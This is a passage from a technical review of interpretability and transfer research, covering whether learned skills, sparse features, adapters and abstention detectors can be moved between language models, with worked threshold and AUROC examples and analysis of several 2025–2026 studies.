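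The projected edit was also about fifty times smaller than the full one, and its best strength setting, 0.70, didn't offset this. A fairer comparison would scale both to the same size. The full edit's success also needs checking, because it depends heavily on the choice of layers. A slightly stricter threshold excluded three layers, and most of the gain in number theory disappeared. The study therefore gives good reason not to filter an edit through a few selected features, but it doesn't show that sparse features in general can't carry a skill.

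### Sparse adapters for reasoning

The best evidence that they can comes from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the computation of an MLP layer. Hu and colleagues trained one for each of 28 layers to imitate only what fine-tuning had changed:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{host}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{donor}(x)$$

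The donor was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The host was a hybrid that combined the donor's attention layers and embeddings with the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On its own, the hybrid gave short answers and showed little sign of reasoning, so the donor's attention layers and embeddings were not enough.

With the adapters, the hybrid wrote answers as long as the donor's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. The adapters were very sparse. Each had 8,192 features, of which an average of 0.1 to 10 were active per token, depending on the version. Without adapters, the hybrid's top prediction differed from the donor's on 28.5% of tokens. Even the sparsest version reduced this to 13.6%, while directly fine-tuning the hybrid's MLP layers reduced it to 8.5%.

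This may have worked so much better than Uyar's module because Hu and colleagues put adapters at every layer, gave the host the donor's attention, and trained the adapters to match the donor's final predictions as well as its activations. Training on the predictions makes the adapters partly a product of training on the task, which is fine for studying what fine-tuning changed but makes the result weaker evidence about whether components can be lifted.

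When a language model classified 7,000 of the features, only 8.6% seemed specific to reasoning. About 48% looked like general language features, and 37% responded to technical content. Hu and colleagues infer that much of the benefit of reasoning training may come from knowledge of the subject. However, the labels describe the texts on which features fire, and such descriptions can miss what a feature does, as they did for the fur and dog detectors.

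Hu and colleagues found that a smaller group of 5,623 features, or 2.4% of the total, did control one habit, interrupting an answer with words like "wait". Some promote such words directly, and others fire on formatting tokens in the prompt. Removing both kinds cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens. Adding only these features to the hybrid, which hardly ever wrote "wait", raised its rate to 8.2. A set of 50,000 random features had less effect.

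The 5,623 features were enough to make the model sound hesitant, but its ability to solve problems depended mainly on the rest of the model. Removing these features cut answers to less than half their length and left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a hard maths competition, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%.

Hu and colleagues did not try the adapters in an unrelated model, or in the original Qwen model without the donor's attention. The closest they came to testing a second host was using the adapters to suppress the hesitation features in the donor itself. This shortened the donor's answers with a slight loss of accuracy at half strength, but made its output incoherent at full strength. It was an easy test of portability, because the adapters had learned to reproduce the donor's activations.

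### Skills stored as weight differences

*Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models Via Modular SkillPacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "transferable" more loosely. It describes a method intended to move skills between models with different architectures. A strong source model, such as Qwen2.5 72B, writes training examples. The researchers fine-tune all the weights of a smaller target model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, on those examples, subtract its original weights, and compress the difference into a SkillPack. Adding the SkillPack back to the target restores the skill, and removing it restores the original model.

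This works well as storage. Du and colleagues made packs from three versions of Llama 7B specialised in medicine, finance and law. The original model averaged 45.7 across the three subjects, and using the matching specialist for each subject raised the average to 49.7. One copy of Llama with all three packs averaged 49.6 and used 9.1 billion parameters, compared with 21 billion for three separate specialists.

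A SkillPack stores compressed changes to a model rather than a set of sparse features. The compression removes small changes to the embeddings and approximates the changes to the attention and MLP layers with simpler matrices, but it doesn't separate the skill into interpretable parts. The layers that Al-Zuraiqi saved as files are similar in that respect. The skill moves between architectures as written examples, and the pack records how one target model changed after learning from them. Du and colleagues made separate packs for Llama and Qwen targets, and their main experiments don't test a pack made for one in the other.

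There is no general reason for a skill to be sparse. Training can spread a change over many small adjustments, and a dense module can keep all of them. In the function-calling study discussed in the next section, a dense module outperformed a sparse one.

### Modules written for one model and moved to others

In the experiments so far, the module learned its skill from examples or from a donor's activations. In *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026), the coding agent Claude Code instead wrote small programs directly as network weights and attached them to a frozen Qwen3-0.6B. The agent ran the model, looked for mistakes that followed a pattern, wrote a module to fix them, and kept it if the score rose. Each module stays off until it is needed, so the model otherwise behaves exactly as before.

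A calculator module raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. Nine modules together raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 41% to 55%. The second result is less clear-cut because keeping whatever raises the score can fit modules to the quirks of the benchmark. A fair estimate would use questions the agent had never worked on.

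Papailiopoulos moved modules built for Qwen3-0.6B into other models. They worked in Qwen3-1.7B, to a small extent in Qwen3-4B, and in some models from other families, including SmolLM2 and Granite. Each move required refitting the connections that carry information into and out of the module.

| Study | What carries the skill | Sparse features? | Tested in a host it wasn't fitted to? |
|---|---|---|---|
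| Uyar | Module at two layers | Yes | No |
| Lei and colleagues | Weight edit | Only when projected | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Adapters at 28 layers | Yes | Only in the donor, to suppress features |
| Du and colleagues | Compressed weight difference | No | Not in the main experiments |
| Papailiopoulos | Programs written as weights | No, not learned features | Yes, with refitted connections |

Like the probe law and the steering law, the refitted connections translate what the module reads and what it writes. The computation between them doesn't depend on the host's coordinates. In the calculator's case, if the connections are simple, they can't do five-digit multiplication by themselves, so the module must be doing it. Bansal and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of module and connections in a similar way by stitching in an untrained network.

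That case would be harder to make for modules that respond to the host's reasoning. One of them detects likely mistakes and makes the model reconsider, which raised accuracy on primary-school maths problems from 52% to 56%. Its input connections have to detect signs of a mistake in the host's activations, so refitting them in a new host could amount to training a new detector.

These modules show that a component can be portable when someone designs it with a fixed function and a clear boundary. No network learned the programs, so they aren't evidence that the parts of a trained network have such boundaries.

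### Separable is not the same as portable

Networks can be trained to have clearer boundaries between their parts. A part is separable if it still does its job when removed from its network or used without most of the other parts. It is portable if it does that job in a different network. Separability helps with the problem of skills spread over many components, but it doesn't give two networks the same coordinates.

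In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a language model whose parts are meant to be separable. The model, also called EMO, is a mixture of experts, a transformer in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token. In an ordinary model of this kind, experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions or punctuation, so almost any document needs most of them. During training, EMO's router averages its expert scores over a whole document, uses the averages to select a pool of experts, and picks every token's experts from that pool. As a result, experts that handle the same subject come to be used together, without anyone labelling the subjects.

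EMO has 128 experts in each layer. Keeping only the quarter most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. The same cuts lowered the accuracy of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model by about 10 and 15 points. With all its experts, EMO did about as well as the ordinary model on most tests.

A subset of experts still relies on EMO's own attention layers, embeddings and router. Wang and colleagues removed 32 experts per layer, fine-tuned them as a smaller model, and put them back. The full model improved, but did not perform as well as the smaller one. This method is useful for updating a model, but it returns the experts to the network they came from. A different model's router would also have to learn when to use them.

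Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI separated much smaller parts in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. To find the circuit for a task, they froze as many components as possible at their average activation without letting performance fall below a set level. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights can be understood one at a time.

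One circuit determines whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP layer writes two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, but its four main components have 41 connections, so even in this clean case most of their connections are outside the circuit.

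Gao and colleagues also linked a sparse model to an ordinary dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal from double to single quotation marks and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test with a different signal had a weaker effect. This is a grade 3 result between two networks, but the researchers had trained the sparse network to match that dense one, so it doesn't show that the signal would work in a network trained independently. Sparse training also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of similar ability.

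Weight-sparse networks could still make portability easier to test. Rotating a sparse weight matrix usually makes its zeros nonzero, so two sparse networks can't differ by an arbitrary rotation, as McCann's Pythia models seem to. They would differ mainly in the order, sign and scale of their coordinates, which are easier to match. One could train two sparse networks from different random starting points, match their coordinates, move the quotation-mark circuit from one to the other, and check whether the second network still closes its strings correctly.

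## Abstention as a counterexample: what moved and what did not

Whether a model should abstain can depend on what it has learned, so the right decision often differs between networks, whereas the right way to close a Python string is the same in all of them. Suppose a donor has learned the answers to 80 of 100 questions and a host has learned only 50 of those 80. A component that perfectly reproduced the donor's decisions would make the host answer all 80, including the 30 whose answers it hasn't learned.

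The component therefore has to respond to the host's knowledge. An activation patch can't do this, because the donor has already computed the decision. A transplanted head might, but only if the host represents its uncertainty in a form the head can use.

Some kinds of abstention are easier to move than this. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) follows an earlier survey in sorting abstention by its cause: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, or a conflict with human values. When the question is ambiguous, a tool is missing, or a passage doesn't contain the answer, the reason to abstain is in the prompt, so the right decision is the same for every model. Most of the experiments below involve this easier kind. Even the ones about missing knowledge mainly use invented people and books, which no model could know.

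### A good detector with the wrong threshold

Abstention also needs a threshold. Suppose a component gives each question a score and the model abstains when the score is above 1. In the donor, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for answerable questions and 2 for unanswerable ones. The donor then abstains on 16% of answerable questions and 84% of unanswerable ones.

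Now suppose the same component works in a host, but every score there is 2 points higher. Answerable questions now score 2 on average, well above the old threshold, so the host wrongly abstains on 84% of them.

The component still ranks questions as well as before, because adding 2 to every score doesn't change their order. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a random unanswerable question scores higher than a random answerable one. The difference between two such scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ both before and after the shift, so the AUROC remains $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

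| Scores in the host | Threshold | Answerable questions wrongly refused | Unanswerable questions caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the donor's | 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |
| 2 higher | 1 | 84% | 99.9% | 0.92 |
| 2 lower | 1 | 0.1% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Half as large | 1 | 2% | 50% | 0.92 |
| 2 higher | 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |

A constant difference between the host's and donor's activations is enough to produce this kind of shift. If the donor's activation is $x$ and the host's is $x + c$, a component that reads along $r$ gets $r \cdot (x + c) = r \cdot x + r \cdot c$ in the host, so every score moves by $r \cdot c$. Steering has the same direct effect, because adding $m$ times a unit-length abstention direction $d$ to an activation $x$ changes the reading along $d$ from $d \cdot x$ to $d \cdot x + m$, whatever the question. At that layer, a steering vector can make abstention more or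 less likely, but it can't make the reading better at separating the questions the model should answer from those it shouldn't.

### Three modules for calling functions

*Same-Size Capability Transfer Reveals a Performance–Localization Tradeoff in Deterministic Function Calling*, which Ali Uyar published independently in 2026, shows how misleading a single score for abstention can be. The host was an instruction-tuned Gemma model with about a billion parameters, and the donor was a model of the same size and family trained to call functions. Each prompt contained a request and a list of available tools. The model had to reply with exactly one JSON object, a structured format that programs can read, containing either a tool's name and arguments or the label NO_TOOL.

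The test had three slices of 640 prompts each. One slice renamed the tools and their arguments and changed their order. Another removed the tool that the request needed. The third contained requests that the listed tools did not support. The correct reply in the last two slices was always NO_TOOL.

Uyar fitted three kinds of module to the difference between the donor's and the host's outputs at one MLP layer, and added each to the frozen host. The sparse module had 256 features, with 16 active at a time. The dense module had almost exactly the same number of parameters as the sparse one, about 590,000. The third was a steering vector of 1,152 numbers.

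Across all three slices, the host got 3.8% of the prompts right and the donor got 17.8%. With the first random seed, the sparse module raised the host to 20.7%, the dense module to 18.5%, and the steering vector, which had only this one seed, to 10.8%. Over three seeds, however, the dense module did better, averaging 21.8% against 16.6% for the sparse one and recovering 128% of the gap between host and donor against 91%. Scores on a separate set of prompts without tools fell by about one percentage point or less on average, so neither module did much general damage.

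The confidence interval for the sparse average runs from 11.8% to 20.7%. Its upper end equals the first seed's score, so that seed was probably the sparse module's best run. This matters because the results by slice come from that seed alone.

| Model | Renamed tools | Missing tool | Unsupported request | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 0.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Donor | 53.4% | 0% | 0% | 17.8% |
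| Host with sparse module | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49.5% | 20.7% |
| Host with dense module | 0.2% | 14.7% | 40.8% | 18.5% |
| Host with steering vector | 0.2% | 14.2% | 18.0% | 10.8% |

The donor's one real skill, using renamed tools, did not move at all by this measure. The host got one of 640 prompts right before the intervention and one afterwards, whichever module it had. The host's large gain, which put recovery above 100%, came from declining unsupported requests, which the donor never did correctly.

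The donor never abstained successfully, so this was not a lift of abstention. The overall score is also a poor guide because two-thirds of the prompts require NO_TOOL. A program that always printed NO_TOOL would score 66.7%, more than three times the donor's score.

Uyar concludes that dense modules perform better, while sparse ones reveal more about where the effect is located. The evidence for the second claim is that one selected feature kept 47% of the sparse module's gain, while random single features kept 11% on average. That difference is real, but the selected feature scored 11.7%, barely above the steering vector's 10.8%, so it may be doing little more than pushing the host along one useful direction.

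### Where the abstentions came from

Uyar did not directly test why imitating a donor that never correctly abstains could make the host abstain, but the published error counts allow some inferences.

Better formatting probably accounts for most of the gain in correct abstentions, which rose from 71 to 396 with the sparse module. The module also reduced the number of unreadable replies from 391 to 92 across the 1,920 prompts. Errors in deciding whether to call a tool fell only from 870 to 817 across the whole test. If the module had made the host better at holding back from calling tools, wrongful tool calls should have fallen by about 325, the same as the gain in correct abstentions.

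We can set an upper limit on how many of the new abstentions could have replaced tool calls by assuming that every failed abstention was either unreadable or a tool call.

- Without a module, the host failed on 1,209 of the 1,280 prompts that required abstention. Its unreadable replies and wrong decisions about calling a tool total 1,261 over all three slices, so 52 of them must have been on renamed tools.
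- With the sparse module, the same calculation leaves 25 on renamed tools.
- Wrongful tool calls on the abstention prompts therefore numbered at most 870 before and at least 792 afterwards, a fall of no more than 78.

At least 247 of the 325 additional abstentions, or about three-quarters, must then correspond to a fall in unreadable replies. One plausible explanation is that the host was already declining many unsupported requests in ordinary prose, which the scoring counted as failures. The module would then have transferred the donor's JSON format but not its tendency to always call a tool. In Uyar's other study, the module also mostly recovered a way of answering. Examining the host's unreadable replies would show whether this explanation is right.

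The study also used a looser score that takes the first valid JSON object and ignores anything after it. On both abstention slices, every model got the same result under this score as under the strict one, so extra text after a correct answer can't be the explanation.

The counts are evidence against the module simply making NO_TOOL more likely everywhere. The host with the sparse module abstained on half of the unsupported requests but wrongly abstained on at most 25 of the 640 prompts with renamed tools (4%), so something in the host was distinguishing the two. The host did much worse when only the required tool was missing, perhaps because such requests look like ones the remaining tools could handle.

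The choice of settings may also have helped. Uyar searched four layers and a range of gains, and any search for the best overall score would favour settings that increase abstention, because most of the test rewards it.

On the renamed tools, the host chose the wrong tool about half as often with the sparse module, but its errors in argument names more than doubled, from 175 to 396. Under the looser score, accuracy on this slice rose from 14.1% to 18.1%, compared with the donor's 62.8%. The host seems to have become better at picking a tool without learning to use the new argument names. That would make sense for a module at an MLP layer, because copying an unfamiliar name from the list of tools requires attention heads, and the host was still using its own.

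### Borrowed head positions in medical models

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, compared abstention with another behaviour in two models that answer questions about medical images. In one experiment, they added a sentence asserting a wrong answer and looked for attention heads that made the model follow the text over the image, which they call arbitration heads. In the other, they blacked out the part of the image needed for the answer, so that the model should have replied "unknown", and looked for heads that made it answer anyway. They call these brake heads, a confusing name because removing them increases abstention.

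They found both kinds by removing one head at a time and selecting those whose removal reduced the failure with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Each set contained about six to ten of a model's 1,152 heads, and the two sets did not overlap.

Both interventions worked in Hulu-Med 4B, the model where the researchers had found the heads. When misleading text came just before the question, the model followed it on 44.6% of prompts. Removing six arbitration heads lowered this to 14.4%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 40.8%. Removing the brake heads raised the rate at which the model answered "unknown" on obscured images from 37.9% to 65.2%.

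Zhu and colleagues then removed from each model the heads selected in the other. Removing arbitration heads this way helped in all four tests. The share of prompts on which the model resisted the misleading text rose by 18.0 points in Hulu-Med and 12.0 in InternVL3.5 4B on one benchmark, and by 5.1 and 2.8 points on another. Removing brake heads this way did not help. The table gives the change in the rate of "unknown" answers on obscured images, in percentage points.

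| Model and benchmark | Own brake heads removed | Random heads removed | Other model's brake heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med, SLAKE | +27.3 | +7.6 | −3.0 |
| Hulu-Med, HealMed-VQA | +19.8 | +8.4 | −2.8 |
| InternVL, SLAKE | +9.7 | −6.5 | 0.0 |
| InternVL, HealMed-VQA | +12.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

In Hulu-Med, the borrowed selection did worse than random heads. Brake heads also transferred unevenly between datasets within the same model. The set found on SLAKE raised Hulu-Med's "unknown" rate on HealMed-VQA by 21.6 points, slightly more than the set found on HealMed-VQA itself. But the HealMed-VQA set raised the rate on SLAKE by only 4.6 points.

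This experiment transferred only a list of head positions, such as "layer 33, head 7", not weights or activations. Its failure shows that the heads that suppress abstention sit in different places in the two models. Moving one of these heads with its weights might still work. The positive result has the same limitation, because the arbitration heads that worked in each host were the host's own.

Positions may have transferred only because the models are related. Both have 36 layers and a width of 2,560, as does Qwen3-4B, and Zhu and colleagues describe Hulu-Med as having a Qwen backbone. If they share an ancestor, the failure of the brake heads is more striking, since shared ancestry made most weight transplants work. It would also help to know whether random heads from the same middle layers would have done as well as the borrowed arbitration heads.

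In one comparison, removing brake heads reduced accuracy on clear images even in the models where they were found, by 9.3 points for Hulu-Med and 11.1 for InternVL. If the lost answers became "unknown", the intervention lowered the threshold for abstaining on all images, as well as helping the model recognise bad ones.

### When the ranking survives and the decision rule fails

*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a close match to the threshold example. The researchers attached a small network to frozen Qwen2.5 models and trained it to edit the residual stream so that the model would pick one of two answers or "cannot answer". They trained the network on one dataset and tested it on others without changing the host model, so they were testing transfer to new questions rather than to a new host.

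With the editing network trained on questions that require combining several facts, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly abstained on 27% of answerable items in a sentence-completion test and 26% in a test of choosing the likelier explanation. Yet its "cannot answer" scores still separated answerable from unanswerable items well, with an AUROC between 0.918 and 0.970 across the tests.

Luo and colleagues then replaced the trained decision rule with a new threshold that made the model abstain on the quarter of items most likely to be unanswerable. Overall accuracy (correct answers plus correct abstentions) rose from 68.2% to 74.4% on the first test and from 73.3% to 81.0% on the second, so most of the loss on new data had come from the decision rule.

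However, the training had added nothing that transferred. When the researchers gave the original model a "cannot answer" option and set its threshold in the same way, it scored 78.4% and 81.5%, slightly better than the trained version on both tests.

The smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model abstained too often in some tests and too rarely in another. After training on one dataset, it wrongly abstained on 91% and 70% of the answerable items in two others. After training on a different dataset, it abstained on only 8% of the unanswerable items in a new test. These errors resemble those of the hosts in the earlier table whose scores were 2 points too high or too low, although a poor ranking could also have caused them.

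A simpler detector transferred much better between datasets. For each of four question-answering datasets, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on questions whose passage contained the answer from the average on questions whose passage did not. They then classified new questions by their scores along this fixed direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this method classified 82.5% of questions correctly on the dataset used to compute the direction, and 80.2% on the other datasets with only the threshold reset. When the researchers trained the editing network to make the same judgement, its accuracy fell from 84.2% on the training dataset to 67.8% on the others, and the accuracy of a LoRA update fell from 91.2% to 68.9%.

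The comparison favours the fixed direction, because only the direction got a new threshold on each dataset. Recalibrating the trained versions would probably narrow the difference but might not remove it, since recalibration recovered only 6 to 8 points in the other experiment and these versions lost 16 and 22.

Sometimes the ranking failed too, which a new threshold can't fix. In the smaller model, a direction from one dataset had an AUROC of 0.465 on another, slightly worse than chance. The AUROC averaged over 20 moves between datasets was 0.74 in the smaller model and about 0.88 in the larger one.

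### Where abstention sits in different models

Two studies of abstention and refusal help explain why a short list of heads might not carry over. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with versions they had trained to refuse both unknowable questions and unsafe requests. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts: one question about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, one unsafe request, and a harmless counterpart to each. They found a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the activations on the harmless counterpart from those on the unknowable or unsafe prompt.

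The two directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. The part specific to missing knowledge stayed near zero through most layers and rose sharply in the last few. In all three specially trained models, removing the ten attention heads that contributed most to this late signal weakened it more than removing random heads did. Son and colleagues describe the process as first committing to refuse and then specifying why. The head-removal test measured an internal signal, but not how often the models abstained.

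Itai and colleagues found that intervening on Qwen3-4B with directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety worked best near the middle of the model, at layers 17 to 20 of 36. The brake heads in the medical models sit later, in layers 31 to 35 of Hulu-Med and 25 to 35 of InternVL. So abstention does not happen at a single depth. A model may form a general tendency to decline in its middle layers, add the reason near the end, and have other late heads that push it to answer anyway. Moving one of these parts would leave the host's other parts unchanged.

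The studies differ on how much the kinds of abstention have in common. Itai and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and safety, and 0.09 to 0.16 between each of these and the direction for ambiguity. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. Son and colleagues used prompts with matching topics and wording for their two kinds of refusal, such as requests for the phone number of a fictional person and of a real one, while Itai and colleagues took factual questions from one source and harmful instructions from another. The studies also used different models and layers.

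Even a weak overlap can have side effects. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, Qwen3-4B invented an actress for a film character it had previously said it did not recall. Adding an abstention direction also made the model decline more answerable questions, as expected from a vector that shifts every score by the same amount. The overlap is also uneven. In Son and colleagues' data, a probe trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. Bosco and Srinivasan moved a detector of harmful requests between models, but that therefore doesn't imply that a detector of missing knowledge would move as well.

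### Would a new threshold be enough?

Someone who believes that abstention can be lifted could reply that these failures are mostly calibration errors. A threshold is a single number, and choosing it on separate examples is as fair as choosing a gain. If a transplanted detector keeps an AUROC of 0.92, resetting its threshold restores the donor's performance exactly, as in the last row of the table. Luo and colleagues' results support this reply for new datasets, and it is reasonable to expect the same between models wherever the ranking is preserved.

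But setting the threshold requires some knowledge of the host's questions. For the fixed direction, Luo and colleagues used the median score, which worked because exactly half of their questions were unanswerable. Suppose only 10% are unanswerable and the scores follow the bell curves in the example. With a median threshold, the host would refuse about 45% of the answerable questions. Labelled examples from the host would avoid this problem, but for missing knowledge the labels would have to record which questions the host itself answers correctly.

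A new threshold also can't help if adding a component damages the host's ability to tell the cases apart. Luo and colleagues trained an editing network only to improve answers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it lowered the AUROC of their fixed direction from 0.919 to 0.836 on a new dataset. Adding a small map that reconstructs the unedited activations brought the AUROC back up to 0.888. Anyone who adds a module for another skill should therefore check whether the host still abstains as well as before.

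Calibration cannot explain the function-calling results either, because the donor had no successful abstention to calibrate. It is unclear whether calibration would help in the medical models, because the experiment moved only the positions of the heads.

None of the studies described here directly tests whether an abstention head can be moved by copying its weights from one model into another. One could adapt Dahiya and Blondin's transplant of a name-suppressing head by taking two models fine-tuned from the same base, copying an abstention head from one into the other, and reporting the AUROC separately from the rate of wrongful abstention, both before and after resetting the threshold. The test would need to include questions that the donor can answer and the host cannot, because only those would show whether the head responds to the host's own knowledge.
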